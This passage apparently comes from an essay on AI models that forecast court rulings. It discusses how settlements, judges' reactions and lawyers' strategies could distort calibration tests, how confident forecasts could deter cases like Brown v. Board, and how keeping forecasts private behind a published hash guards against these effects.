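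Some evidence supports the first step. Stiglitz cites an experiment in which Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett found that forecasts of legal outcomes brought people's beliefs closer together. The District of Columbia Circuit acted on a similar idea when it began telling parties earlier which judges would hear their case, partly in the hope that more would settle. Neither example shows that language models have changed settlement rates in real litigation.

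If they do, the effect on a calibration test could be hard to detect. Cases in which the model is very confident might be the most likely to settle, leaving too few to check its 90% forecasts. The cases that continue might also be unusual, because a defendant who refuses to settle despite a 90% forecast for the plaintiff may have evidence that the model hasn't seen. Plaintiffs in those cases could then win less than 90% of the time, and a model that was calibrated for all the original lawsuits would look overconfident.

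Forecasts could influence judges too, but it is unclear whether a given judge would follow a forecast to avoid standing out or take it as a reason to reconsider. Stiglitz reports that Chief Justice Roberts has worried that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage". Justice Sotomayor, by contrast, said that successful predictions might mean the justices were not opening their minds enough to new ideas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*.

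Lawyers already use these tools to prepare. Fischer reports in *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns* that the advocate Neal Katyal said an AI system had predicted the justices' questions "almost verbatim". TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026) argues that advocates may gain more than the Court, since much more public material exists about each justice than about most advocates. If a lawyer learns from a model that an argument will probably fail and replaces it, the original forecast may turn out to be wrong because the lawyer acted on it.

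Over time, confident forecasts could discourage lawyers from bringing cases that would change the law. Stiglitz gives the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended legal segregation in public schools in 1954. Thurgood Marshall, who argued it, doubted that the justices were ready to overturn the precedent allowing segregation. A model trained on earlier rulings would probably have predicted a loss, and lawyers who relied on it might not have brought the case. If fewer such cases were brought, models would have fewer new precedents to learn from, and their forecasts might eventually get worse.

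An evaluator can prevent most of these effects within a test by keeping the forecasts private until the court rules and publishing only a hash of them in advance. That doesn't help if the parties are already asking similar models about their own case. The risk is probably greatest for new lawsuits and motions in trial courts, and smaller for appeals that the court has already heard.
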